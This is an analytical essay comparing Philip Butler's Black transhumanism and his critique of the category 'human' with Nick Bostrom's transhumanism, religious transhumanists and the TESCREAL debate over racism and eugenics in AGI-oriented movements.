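# Philip Butler's Black transhumanism compared with mainstream transhumanism and AI-risk thinking

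## What Butler means by Black transhumanism

Black transhumanism is a programme of making and using technology to liberate Black people. The American theologian Philip Butler set it out in a 2019 book. Transhumanists usually describe their project as one for humanity in general, so Butler's version raises the question of what happens to transhumanism when it aims to liberate a particular people.

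Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to extend their lives and their mental and physical capacities. Posthumanism is the separate view that "the human" should no longer be the centre or measure of value. Butler approaches both through liberation theology, which starts from the situation of oppressed people and judges belief by whether it helps to free them. Some prominent transhumanists, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also write about the dangers of AI. They discuss existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and alignment, meaning the work of making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend for it.

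Butler is an associate professor at Iliff School of Theology in Denver, where he also directs the AI Institute, according to the school's faculty page *Philip Butler*. His professorship combines theology with "Black posthuman artificial intelligence systems". Religion News Service, in *Philip Reed-Butler, Black AI and the future of healing* (2026), uses the surname Reed-Butler and introduces him as the founder of Seekr, a Black conversational AI for mental health. His main statement of Black transhumanism is *Black Transhuman Liberation Theology* (2019). He later edited *Critical Black Futures* (2021), a collection about futures in which Black people thrive and hold power. Orbis Books scheduled his second monograph, *Still Black, Posthuman*, for October 2026.

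Before he turned to technology, Butler earned degrees at Morehouse College and Emory University's Candler School of Theology, then went to Claremont School of Theology for a doctorate on neuroscience and spirituality. He told Haley Griese in *An Interview with Dr. Philip Butler* (2022) that he was doing his coursework there around the time of Trayvon Martin, Freddie Gray and Sandra Bland, whose deaths made him rethink what his scholarship was for. He concluded that if he disliked the reality he lived in, he had to be deliberate about creating another, and he came to see technology as a means of doing so.

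### Technology, language and the body

In his 2019 book, Butler defines technology as "any system that can manifest itself in the natural world." The system may be open or closed, simple or complex. It may reproduce itself or produce something else, and it may arise without human involvement. Under this definition, smartphones, rice fields, languages and digestive tracts are all technologies.

Language counts because people use it to build the reality they live in, including their sense of what they can do. Butler calls language a prosthetic. His example is code-switching, which means changing how one speaks to suit the company. Black speakers put on a version of the language to get safely through a setting, then take it off. The word "human" is part of the same prosthetic, but nobody can take it off completely because too much of contemporary society depends on it.

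The body qualifies for the same reasons. It consists of biological systems that maintain themselves, make other things and constantly change. Butler told Griese that personality, identity and sexuality emerge from those systems.

A definition this broad makes Butler's advice hard to apply. *Interest in Artificial Intelligence Paves Future for CST Alumnus*, from Claremont School of Theology, lists as the book's first main lesson that everything is technology. If so, the advice to use technology for liberation doesn't single out any course of action. But the definition also gives Butler a different starting point, which is that Black people already live with and in technology and so do not have to catch up with it. His grandmother had a pacemaker for ten years and was therefore, on his account, transhuman without knowing it. This leaves open who directs the process and to what end. Jacob Boss's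 review in Reading Religion, *Black Transhuman Liberation Theology* (2021), identifies "intentionality" as one of the book's main themes. Butler needs that theme because his definition doesn't settle what technology should be used for, so people have to choose deliberately.

### The argument against the category "human"

"Black folks are not human," Butler writes at the start of the first chapter, echoing Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer from Martinique. Butler is attacking the standard for who counts as human, whereas a racist who said the same thing would mean that Black people fall short of it.

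Butler begins with how people have used the word "human". They have used it to name a species, but also to rank people by worth, with the white European man as the model and everyone else placed by their distance from him. In *Thinking of a Master Plan* (2024), an essay for the Georgetown Law Journal, Butler calls the human "a technology of white supremacy" and compares it to the chain of being in Thomas Aquinas, where a creature's value depends on how near it is to the top.

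Butler also considers the experience of Black people who have claimed the word "human" for themselves. He grants that those whom society classifies as human receive certain rights, but says that in America those rights "evaporate in disparate proportions when the recipient is Black." He also cites Fanon, who wrote that Black people want to be white while white people labour to become human. If Fanon is right, assimilation doesn't protect even the Black people who achieve it.

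Butler argues that even disputing what "human" ought to mean is a way of participating in the system that ranks people by it. In his view, Black people who insist on their humanity help to keep the ranking in place, so he invites them to "unsubscribe". Disappointment alone would not be a reason to give up the word, since one might keep it and demand that others honour it.

On Butler's view, white people are not human either; they only benefit from the classification. The most obvious misreading is that he places Black people below a status that others really have. For him, the wrong lies entirely in how people are treated. He told Claremont School of Theology that the term "human" serves to create "barriers to human treatment", and his own use of the word in that phrase suggests how hard it is to avoid. He acknowledges this difficulty in the book, where he says that any European language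 keeps some tie to European power and does not claim to have solved the problem.

Fanon wanted to keep the word "human" but give it a better meaning, a "new man" whom Europe had failed to produce. Butler thinks this restarts the problem. In his essay *Aimé Césaire*, for the Political Theology Network, he sides instead with Césaire, the Martinican poet and politician, whom he reads as rejecting humanity altogether as part of the cage that colonialism built. Butler thinks declaring the humanity of one's own people does not go far enough, because "humanism cannot be destroyed without destroying the human."

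A serious historical objection to all this is that people have made real gains by claiming their humanity. The article *African Studies Keyword Human* traces the demand for inclusion in a universal humanity back to the struggle against slavery. In 1968 striking Black sanitation workers in Memphis carried signs reading "I Am a Man", and the city eventually recognised their union and raised their pay. Benjamin Davis (2025), in *Another Humanity*, points out that any claim to human rights depends on some notion of the human, and argues that this notion is enough to motivate a move towards a decolonised future. Davis draws partly on Sylvia Wynter and Édouard Glissant, two Caribbean thinkers whom Butler also uses, so the disagreement is partly about who has read them correctly. Another Political Theology Network essay describes the "planetary humanism" of the British scholar Paul Gilroy, who follows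 Césaire's critique of the West but keeps the idea of the human because pain, grief and care for loved ones are common to everyone.

Butler claims that the rights fail Black people disproportionately, not that they are imaginary, so a list of victories does not refute him. He could also reply that protection is less than liberation, because a people may win a court case or a contract and still live on terms that others set.

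This reply supports the claim that the word "human" has been insufficient. It gives much weaker support to Butler's stronger statement that the term has produced no "concrete manifestation of Black liberation", which is true only if liberation is defined so strictly that the end of slavery does not count. Uneven protection is also as much a reason to enforce rights as to abandon the language of rights. The argument needs evidence that using the word strengthens the hierarchy today, but here Butler offers only the word's history.

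Butler's later work may offer a middle path. American constitutional protections are mostly worded in terms of "persons" and "citizens", and *Thinking of a Master Plan* keeps the idea of a person but extends it to anything that exists. The essay includes a short story set in a future Chicago, where Black communities own their data and live off the proceeds. This becomes possible after a landmark court case holds that a person's data is legally the same as their body. So even in Butler's fiction, change depends in large part on a legal victory, though one won without an appeal to humanity. He would probably not be satisfied with replacing "human" with "person" or "citizen", however, because in the same essay he names citizenship alongside humanity as a basis on which Western law has left Black life unprotected.

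Butler asks himself why he calls Black people "transhuman" when the word contains "human". He answers that transhumans "do not carry the same boundaries as humans". They are always becoming something, while remaining material. The term is a placeholder, because what Black people are "has yet to be determined". This sense of the word is looser than the one that covers his grandmother, who was transhuman because of a device in her chest. In the book, Black people are already transhuman because a changing body is itself technology.

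### The foundation and the programme

The argument against "human" is part of what Butler calls Black posthumanism. Black transhumanism is the programme he builds on it, which is to make and use technology for Black liberation. Both *Thinking of a Master Plan* and the abstract of his article *On Demon Time* (2023) explicitly place Black posthumanism before Black transhumanism.

The order matters because either half could go wrong alone. Butler fears that enhancement without the critique would continue an Enlightenment project that pursues progress regardless of who gets left behind. Posthumanism without the word "Black" has also drawn criticism. An essay at the Critical Posthumanism Network cites the geographer Kathryn Yusoff's charge that posthumanism has a "racial blindness" at its heart.

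Butler also distinguishes two ways of being posthuman. Some people might become posthuman through technological advancement, as transhumanists hope. Others are posthuman because they have stopped identifying as human or seeing humans as the centre of the universe, which people can do today without any technology. His Chicago story includes both. In it, a chip turns emotion into powers such as flight and invisibility, and society has changed its understanding of what a body is.

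Butler's extreme example of the technological kind is the "transformer" in *The Black Posthuman Transformer* (Butler, 2019), which merges with technology inside its cells; wearable devices would not be enough. Its skin cells contain graphene, its white blood cells are nanobots that it reprograms at will, and it can turn a finger into a machine gun. Butler contrasts it with the cyborg, the usual emblem of merged human and machine, which he criticises for remaining an assembly of parts with boundaries between them. He traces that habit of dividing things into compartments to European thought. Butler presents the transformer as speculation, and says that loans and venture capital could not bring it about without a wider shift in which Black people take up enhancement as a common goal. He also describes the transformer as committing its life to the freedom of "those who reflect its existence".

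### Vitality, brain research and revolt spirituality

Butler's theology has no rescuer. In *Heaven in the Here and Now* (2024), he told Mashaun Simon that he is a physicalist, that whatever exists here is all there is, and that heaven, if anyone wants it, is here too. Liberation theologians use the phrase God's "preferential option" to mean that God takes the side of the poor or of Black people. When Butler looked at American society during his coursework, he could not see that it made any difference whether God cared.

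Butler replaces an intervening God with vitality, which he defines, in a passage Boss quotes, as "the underlying force that enlivens and permeates all existence". The book draws on Bantu and Yoruba thought but departs from both on one point, because Butler holds that no being is more divine or closer to the source than another. This extends his objection to the category "human" into metaphysics. It also explains why he can treat making technology as a spiritual act, since he recognizes no higher realm for the spirit.

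It is less clear how Butler, a physicalist, arrives at a life force. In the transformer essay, Butler starts from the indeterminate movement of subatomic particles and concludes that a "vital energy of intentional variability" lies beneath everything. But physical indeterminacy accounts for chance, not intention, so the intention must come from the religious traditions or from Butler's own thinking.

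Butler's use of brain research is better supported, partly because he relies on it for less. According to Boss, the book's third chapter reviews spiritual practices that researchers have studied with brain imaging. Butler wants people to choose their practices knowing what those practices do to the brain and body, and he says he is not looking for the cause of spiritual experience. He would like researchers to apply the same methods to Black practices of every kind, from cooking to protest, and he asks readers to recognise rioting as a form of spirituality. By 2022 he had widened his definition to match, telling Griese that spirituality is anything a person does regularly, because what people do reveals their beliefs better than what they profess. Technology could then help find the practice that works best for a particular person's body. He wants these practices to help people endure, because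 racial killings keep happening and people who must mourn also need some inner continuity if the work for freedom is not to stop each time.

A scan may show that a practice calms someone, but not whether that calm helps them to go on organising or to put up with things. Butler is guessing at what researchers would find if they studied riots and cooking. Boss, who admires the book, hopes Butler will also engage with critics who warn of physical and psychological risks in contemplative practice.

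The last chapter turns these ideas into a strategy, which Butler calls revolt spirituality. He first considers four alternatives: love and peace, violent insurrection, assimilation, and Afro-pessimism, the view that modern society depends on anti-Blackness and cannot shed it. His own proposal rests on particularity, intentionality, and the joining of spirituality with technology. Over several generations, Black people would accumulate positions of power and physically dismantle unjust systems, a process he calls an "upward apocalypse". He illustrates the plan with a short science fiction story, which conveys its direction but is less clear about who should take which position, or when.

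Butler told Simon that he may not live to see the result, though children or grandchildren might. He argues that Black people have to move from consuming technology to making it, or they will always be on the receiving end of "somebody else's future". Many reach the internet only by phone, and writing code is much harder on a phone than on a laptop. He points out that churches often have money, rooms and recording equipment that sit unused during the week. As modest first steps, they could buy a couple of computers and have younger members teach older ones.

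## Enhancement and salvation: Butler beside Bostrom and the religious transhumanists

Butler takes his working definition of transhumanism from Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Both think that people should use technology to change themselves and that the chance to do so should not be limited to a few. They disagree about whom the change is for and who should direct it.

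### Bostrom's case for enhancement

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) starts from the limits of human bodies and minds. A life of seven or eight decades is too short to finish many of the projects people care about. Human brains may be unable to grasp some truths, much as a chimpanzee cannot grasp philosophy. People cannot see infrared light, and many lack the willpower to keep to a diet. Bostrom thinks the ways of living and feeling now open to humans are a tiny part of what is physically possible, and that some of the rest may be extremely valuable.

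Bostrom argues that people may have reason to want these other ways of living even if nobody can imagine them. He uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, were you perfectly acquainted with it and thinking clearly. A posthuman form of understanding could therefore already be among your values, even though you cannot yet appreciate it. This shows only that such values may exist, so Bostrom recommends exploring carefully and in small steps.

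Bostrom sets three conditions for the project: humanity must avoid destroying itself, technology must advance, and access must be wide, ideally giving everybody the opportunity to become posthuman. His reasons for wide access include fairness, solidarity and self-interest, since wide access improves your own chances. He also uses access to argue for moving quickly, because 150,000 people die every day without having had the opportunity.

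Bostrom (2005) argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that enhancement should be voluntary. He defends "morphological freedom", meaning that people should have broad discretion over which technologies they use on their own bodies. He cites the coercive eugenics programmes of the twentieth century as a reason to keep governments from imposing one ideal on everyone.

Bostrom says on his website that he is mostly thinking about AI, and that his *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) "Feels like from another era." In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he expects superintelligent AI to lengthen lives by speeding up medicine until doctors could restore the old and sick to youthful health. He estimates that 170,000 people die each day. In his simplest model, people today have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

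Bostrom argues that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or "downtrodden" should want superintelligence sooner than comfortable people do, despite the risk that it kills everyone, because they are more likely to die waiting or have less to lose. For the poor, this depends on the new medicine from superintelligence reaching them. Bostrom also treats their poverty as fixed when working out how much danger they should accept. Butler's programme starts with the poverty itself, which other people help to maintain and could help to end.

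### Three objections from Butler's book

Boss's review of Butler lists four objections to popular forms of transhumanism: that they have racist roots, that transhumanists speak for a universal human, that they imagine a technological utopia will wipe out race and racism, and that they do not engage with African innovation.

Butler writes that transhumanists see race as "inconsequential". When they say "race" they mean the human race, and they set aside the histories, cultures and class positions that come with racial difference. A planner who means to design for humanity in general may then design for the kind of person who comes to mind first.

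Bostrom can reply that he has no such model person. In the FAQ, he says progress happens when more people can shape themselves and their lives according to their deepest values. Under that rule, people are free to follow Butler's programme or to have no enhancement at all.

This is a good answer to the worry about conformity, but people can choose only from what somebody has built. Butler wants Black people to be among the builders, and wide access could still leave them only as customers. Bostrom wants to promote science and entrepreneurship generally, and nothing in his account reserves them for one race. The remaining dispute is whether general encouragement is enough when some communities start with much less money and equipment. Butler has the better case here, since Bostrom concedes that productivity growth, his rough proxy for technological progress, leaves out how fairly people share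 the gains.

The subtitle of Butler's 2018 article *Making Enhancement Equitable* refers to "the inclusion of black bodies in human enhancement." Bostrom's universalism makes inclusion easier to defend than Butler's position does. If a clinic offers a treatment to white patients and withholds it from Black ones, Bostrom can say that everyone has the same claim to it. Butler has told Black people to stop claiming things as humans, so he must either base the complaint on something else, such as personhood, or turn to a clinic that Black people run.

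The objection about a utopia where technology has made race disappear fits Bostrom less well, because he lists a diversity of races, creeds and lifestyles among the things he wants to preserve. He calls racism unacceptable and gives a specifically transhumanist reason for opposing it now: humanity may one day branch into different kinds of beings, who will need wider moral sympathies than people have today. He also says that discrimination involving enhanced people would call for social remedies, and that work on tolerance can begin now.

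Butler could still object to how Bostrom explains racism. In the dignity paper, Bostrom lists racism with disease, murder and torture as evils that spring from human nature, and says that people may reform their natures. A better brain might cure racism if it is a defect in human nature, but if it lies mainly in who owns land, runs schools and writes laws, people could become kinder and most of it would remain. Bostrom mentions laws and institutions, but his remedy for prejudice is mostly a climate of acceptance. Butler's revolt spirituality targets the unjust systems themselves.

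Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) discusses Prometheus, Daedalus and the medieval alchemists, but not African thought. A transhumanist could say that an idea's origin has no bearing on whether it is true. Bostrom also describes the wish to gain new capacities as being as old as the species, which would mean it never belonged to Europe. But he supports wide access partly because more participants might explore more of the posthuman realm. People who start from different traditions might well look in different places, so his own argument gives him a reason to consider African thought.

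Drawing on Bantu and Yoruba thought, Butler holds that no being is closer to the divine than another. The FAQ, by contrast, describes transhumanists who yearn for intellects as far above human genius as humans are above other primates. Butler objects to the word "human" because it ranks people, and he could see this aspiration as an extension of the same ranking.

Bostrom distinguishes between dignity as moral status, which entitles everyone to basic respect, and dignity as excellence, which people have in different amounts. A posthuman might have more excellence without having higher moral status. He points out that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white peoples, and he sees no reason why including posthumans should reduce anyone else's moral status.

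The distinction between excellence and status is sound, but Butler's history of the word "human" is largely about people ignoring it. Europeans claimed greater excellence and treated it as higher status. Bostrom's argument depends on institutions that can keep the two apart under pressure, and Butler argues that American rights fail to do this for Black people.

### The grandmother's pacemaker

Butler called his grandmother transhuman because she had a pacemaker. He was using what he told Griese was an abbreviated version of Bostrom's definition: "any augmentation of intellectual, psychological and physical capabilities." Bostrom's full version describes a movement that wants to "eliminate aging" and "greatly enhance" human capacities. Butler's version replaces "greatly" with "any" and describes a person's condition rather than their views.

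Bostrom would probably decline to say whether Butler's grandmother was transhuman. In the FAQ he uses "transhuman" for a stage between human and posthuman, then considers whether modern medicine has already made everyone transhuman. He calls the question "provocative" but not very meaningful, because the concept is too vague to give a clear answer. He mentions the futurist FM-2030, who counted prostheses among the signs of transhumanity and might have counted the pacemaker too, but Bostrom doubts that those signs are valid.

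It is also unclear whether the pacemaker was an enhancement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), writers on the ethics of enhancement usually use the word for biomedical interventions that go beyond restoring or sustaining health. By that definition, a device that keeps a failing heart beating properly would be treatment. The entry also describes how hard it is to maintain this distinction, since a vaccine prevents disease by strengthening a body that is not yet ill. Bostrom says that people enhance their immune systems by getting vaccinated, without discussing the distinction. So he and Butler both see ordinary medicine and radical enhancement as a continuum, but they differ over whether a point near its beginning should be called "transhuman".

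Butler's category does become too broad. If his grandmother is transhuman because she has a pacemaker, the word at least distinguishes her from people without one. But he also says that Black people are transhuman because a living body is already technology, and by that reasoning everyone is transhuman. The word then can't distinguish a woman who got a pacemaker from a woman who needed one and never got it, which is the difference someone worried about equitable enhancement most needs to describe.

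Bostrom's definition of technology avoids part of this trouble because it includes only useful things that somebody deliberately created. It is still broad, covering legal systems, double-entry accounting, pacemakers and rice fields, but it excludes the digestive tract. Butler could adopt this limit with little change to his position, because his programme depends on people acting deliberately.

Butler's example of his grandmother's pacemaker works well as encouragement. He told Griese that he wants to invigorate Black imagination around technology, and a pacemaker in the family makes the subject less foreign than a brain implant in a laboratory would. But his grandmother used the device without designing it, so by Butler's own standard she was still a consumer of technology.

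### The transformer and the cyborg

The Black posthuman transformer is at the other end of Butler's range. A pacemaker is a separate machine inside a body, so it belongs with the cyborg that he wants to leave behind. The transformer has no such separate parts and can even change its gender.

Butler finds some use in the cyborg. He credits the feminist theorist Donna Haraway with using it to upset Western hierarchies, and he discusses Tiffany Barber's reading of an artwork by Wangechi Mutu. Barber sees in the work the wounds of Black women and the need to piece an identity together on purpose. Butler answers that nobody is completely broken all the time. He also thinks a figure made of joined parts shows how neighbouring parts connect but misses the links between distant ones. An artificial hand, for example, connects to a wrist, but it may also affect what work its owner can get and how strangers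 treat them. Butler wants an image in which biology, culture and history act on one another throughout, and he suggests that one could see Mutu's figure as a transformer.

Haraway already meant her cyborg to blur boundaries, so the contrast is less sharp than Butler makes it. He replies that even a blurred boundary still separates two things. That is a fair point about the image, but nanobots in the blood do not obviously represent social entanglement any better than an artificial limb does.

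The transformer is much closer than the grandmother to what Bostrom means by posthuman. The FAQ lists redesigning the human organism with advanced nanotechnology as one route to becoming posthuman. Bostrom and Butler both answer Francis Fukuyama, a leading critic of enhancement. Fukuyama asks why we should not "simply accept our destiny as creatures who modify ourselves", and Butler, on the transformer's behalf, treats the question as an invitation.

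Butler and Bostrom disagree about whether a posthuman needs a body. Bostrom allows that some posthumans may discard theirs and live as information on computer networks. Butler says in his book that this implies a dualism of mind and body. Strictly, it doesn't have to, because Bostrom assumes that a mind is a computational process in the brain, which a computer could reproduce without any separate soul. Butler can still object that uploading treats the particular body as replaceable, since in his account that body, with everything society has attached to it, is where Black life takes place.

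Butler wonders whether others would leave Black people alone long enough to engineer the transformer. George Annas and two fellow bioethicists raise a similar fear from the opposite side, warning that ordinary humans and posthumans might attack each other. Bostrom replies that a well-organised society can hold together despite such divisions, noting that the tallest ninety per cent of people could gang up on the shortest tenth but don't. This example does little to ease Butler's worry, because American law has been organised around race but never around height.

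Bostrom is more careful than Butler about what a powerful new being would want. He says that anyone who creates a being capable of taking over the planet must first make sure that it has humane inclinations. Butler defines the transformer as committed to freedom, but he also says that it can be anything and that only its imagination limits how it changes itself. Such a being could presumably change its commitments too, and Butler does not explain what would keep it committed to freedom.

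### God, death and heaven

Bostrom makes his case without God, and in the dignity paper he sets aside the possibility that posthumans "might offend some supernatural being". His essays still address many of the same concerns as religions. He regards involuntary death as an urgent moral problem, and he recommends freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, since this has "better odds than cremation or burial." He also borrows a puzzle from Christian theology about whether a soul that loses many of its old attributes before entering heaven is still the same person. Bostrom says the same doubt arises for someone who becomes radically posthuman, though he thinks people could gain a good deal of intelligence or lifespan without ceasing to be themselves.

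Religious transhumanists try to connect such hopes with an existing faith. The Mormon Transhumanist Association teaches that science and technology are among the means God provides for human exaltation, including immortality and the resurrection of the dead. The Christian Transhumanist Association describes technology as part of a calling to join in God's renewal of creation, and lists oppression, injustice, illness and death among the things to work against. Ronald Cole-Turner, an American Protestant theologian, traces the word "transhuman" to Dante, who coined an Italian verb for passing beyond the human on the way through paradise. In Dante this change comes by grace, so on Cole-Turner's account Christians had their own transhumanism long before the secular one.

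Butler shares their refusal to wait passively, but he expects no help from God and so gives people the whole task. The two associations see human work as carrying out a divine purpose, and God does for Dante's pilgrim what humans cannot.

In Latter-day Saint scripture, spirit is a refined kind of matter, so a Mormon transhumanist can agree with Butler that everything is material and still expect the dead to rise. Butler does not expect the dead to return. He told Simon that the ancestors "have not left, they're just in a different form", and that the matter here is the same as the matter millions of miles away. But the survival of matter after death does not mean that the person survives, and Bostrom's puzzle about identity applies more strongly once memories and personality are gone.

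Bostrom, the Mormon transhumanists and Butler therefore differ on who is saved. Bostrom wants to rescue as many living individuals as possible, preferably within their own lifetimes. The Mormon transhumanists also hope to save people who died long ago. Butler envisions the salvation of a people over generations. He told Simon that he would find it beautiful to watch others carry on the work, and he speaks of already living in the future he is trying to bring about.

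A Christian transhumanist can hope that God will give life back to the people whose killings turned Butler towards this work, but Butler can offer them only a better world for others. He replies that the God who is supposed to restore them also let them die. He told Simon that he would not want to spend forever with someone who had chosen not to intervene.

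## The charge that transhumanism has racist roots: Butler and the TESCREAL debate

Butler wants to use transhumanism while "pulling away from transhumanism's racist roots", in the words of a heading in his 2019 book. He locates those roots in the European Enlightenment. He argues that transhumanists trace their philosophy to the Enlightenment, that leading Enlightenment philosophers ranked Black people as inferior, and that transhumanists still exclude Black people today by treating race as if it did not matter.

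Transhumanists themselves supply the first premise. In his history of the movement, Bostrom says that transhumanism grew from rational humanism, and he names Immanuel Kant among the thinkers who laid the basis for that humanism. The second premise is also well supported. Butler quotes Kant's claim that Africans have "by nature no feeling that rises above the ridiculous", and notes that Kant dismissed what one Black man said because of the colour of his skin. For support, Kant cited David Hume, who had written in a footnote that he suspected Black people were naturally inferior to whites.

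These two premises show only that transhumanism has some racist ancestors. An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, and the same ancestry can produce opposing views. Bostrom's list of founders also includes the Marquis de Condorcet, who imagined medicine greatly lengthening human life and published an attack on slavery in 1781.

Butler doesn't think a bad origin is disqualifying. The poet Audre Lorde warned that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house. Butler calls the idea that Black people cannot use those tools "faulty", mainly because Black people are already too deep in the world those tools created to get out of it. By that reasoning, he can hardly reject transhumanism for its origins alone.

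So the argument depends on the third premise, which requires Butler to show that the old exclusion still does damage. He told Griese that the transhumanist pursuit of progress lets people justify and continue colonial harm. In the book he says transhumanists are inconsistent because they call for equality when they discuss whose bodies and faculties to improve, but return to a narrow, largely European group when they list who contributed the ideas.

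Bostrom openly condemns racism, so the premise is false if it means that transhumanists say nothing about it. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that transhumanists mention racism as a vice people should outgrow, then plan the future much as they would have if racism had never existed. This criticizes how transhumanists think now, so it doesn't depend on Kant's views about slavery.

### "Human biodiversity"

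Butler supports his third premise by claiming that transhumanist literature has its own term for racialisation, "human biodiversity" (HBD), and that the term hides racial difference by absorbing it into human variety in general. He gives no reference for this and quotes no transhumanist who uses the term.

The anthropologist Jonathan Marks used the phrase as the title of a 1995 book that criticised biological ideas of race, but it is now best known as a label that believers in innate racial differences apply to their own views. Scientific American, in *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, describes it as a rebranding of scientific racism.

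If transhumanists meant the term in that sense, it would damage Butler's argument as well as theirs. People who talk about human biodiversity in this sense think race explains a great deal, so Butler could not use the term as evidence that transhumanists overlook race, though he might use it as evidence of something worse. Without an example from a transhumanist text, his claim that this is the movement's standard vocabulary is unsupported.

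### From Galton to general AI

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace transhumanism to a different racist source, Anglo-American eugenics. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they argue that the push to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do any intellectual task, has the same roots. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they think connect eugenics to the push for AGI.

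The first term in TESCREAL is transhumanism, and the second is extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism whose followers expect intelligence and lifespan to grow without limit. Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to cause a sudden break in human history, and cosmists hope that posthumans will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong, whose members train themselves to reason better and often conclude that AI is the most important thing to work on. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. Longtermists give great weight to the far future because so many people could live in it.

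The historical argument begins with Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by influencing who had children. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which goes through the paper step by step, notes that California sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 to 1979. The link to transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who promoted the word in 1957, writing that control of heredity would let the species transcend itself. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society.

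The first wave of eugenicists had to work through reproduction over generations, as Anuja Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper. Genetic engineering then let eugenicists hope to improve people within one generation. Gebru and Torres describe this as a second wave that started in the 1990s. They present the TESCREAL ideologies as examples of it and the pursuit of AGI as an attempt to create a superior being.

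This line of descent is more direct than Butler's, because Huxley was both a eugenicist and a transhumanist and wanted both movements to improve human heredity, whereas Kant had no programme for enhancing anyone. Whether later transhumanists are also eugenicists depends on the definition. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. This is eugenic if eugenics only has to aim at improving heredity, but not if it requires the state to force people, as California did, because Bostrom wants the choice to be voluntary.

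Gebru and Torres also need to show that discriminatory attitudes survived along with the aim. Jaiswal reports that they cite offensive statements by leading figures, support for the writer Charles Murray, whose work they regard as scientific racism, and a general preoccupation with IQ. One of their examples, which Globaia reproduces, comes from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist who described an internal scoring system in which candidates with an IQ of 100 lost points and only those above 120 could gain them. The rule is good evidence of elitism about intelligence. It does not refer to race, but it would tend to exclude groups that score lower on IQ tests, whatever the reason.

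Gebru and Torres end the paper by recommending that developers stop pursuing AGI and build systems for defined tasks instead. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, and a system that is supposed to do everything has no specific job to test against. Gebru and Torres point to Galactica, which Meta advertised as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got the model to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. This argument does not depend on the genealogy that goes back to Galton. A reader could reject that genealogy and still worry about how to test a system with no fixed purpose, or accept it and think that engineers will find a way to test one.

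### Bostrom's email

Some of the most damaging evidence comes from the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. Torres later revealed messages in which, according to Globaia, leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Members also worried that journalists might call the movement racist or neo-Nazi.

One of the writers was Bostrom, then a student. In an email about the merits of blunt speech, he gave as an example the statement that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said that he believed it, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. In January 2023, after learning that someone was searching the archive, he published the email on his website with an apology. He repudiated the email, called the slur repulsive and said that the message did not represent his views, then or now. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health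 care causes some disparities in cognitive capacity. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise and that he would leave the question to others. He also denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the word.

Critics found Bostrom's answer about genes evasive. It was odd for him to claim a lack of expertise, since he has written at length about raising human intelligence. One can study how to raise intelligence without having a view on why the average scores of groups differ, but he had expressed a view in 1996, and readers of the apology could reasonably want to know whether he still held it.

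Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association two years after he wrote the email, so the email cannot be dismissed as a fringe opinion. It also makes Butler's third premise look too mild for part of the movement, because some early transhumanists were discussing race and ranking people by it. The email does less to discredit Bostrom's published case for enhancement, which rests on limits that all humans share and does not depend on any claim about racial difference.

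### Is there a bundle?

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh answered the TESCREAL thesis in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), before the First Monday paper appeared. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and is a left-wing transhumanist. He and Sennesh object that critics have combined several philosophies into one reactionary package and attributed it to a Silicon Valley cabal. They call the label an excuse for lazy scholarship. They think the futurist philosophies have flaws, and that the left should respond with a better futurism of its own. They were still contesting the acronym two years later, on the podcast episode *Are we living in fast times?* (Bungacast, 2025).

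The accusation of conspiracy thinking goes too far. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky each fit several of the seven labels, and Peter Thiel's funding of Yudkowsky's institute is public knowledge. One can point out overlapping members and donors without imagining a secret plan. Hughes and Sennesh make a stronger case when they object to judging everyone in the group by its worst members. Hughes, for example, is a transhumanist but neither a libertarian nor an admirer of billionaires.

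Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), asks whether the label explains anything. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built with current knowledge would kill everyone, and wants research paused indefinitely. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that if AI is delayed, people it could have saved will die. Both count as TESCREALists. Brennan grants that they share assumptions, for instance that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Gebru and Torres use the bundle to explain the race to build AGI, and it includes Yudkowsky, who is trying to stop that race. Gebru and Torres reply that belief in utopia and belief in apocalypse are closely related, since both involve expecting a godlike machine. This explains what the two men share, but not why the same expectation leads one person to build AGI and another to campaign for a halt.

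*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It traces their talk of millenarian tech believers to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if that history is right, it is no reason to think the critics are wrong, and arguments against transhumanism that rely on Galton have the same problem.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) adopted the genealogy and tried to measure its effects on AI safety research. They used a language model to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Butler's third premise needs this kind of evidence about present practice, though the study concerns AI safety and not transhumanism.

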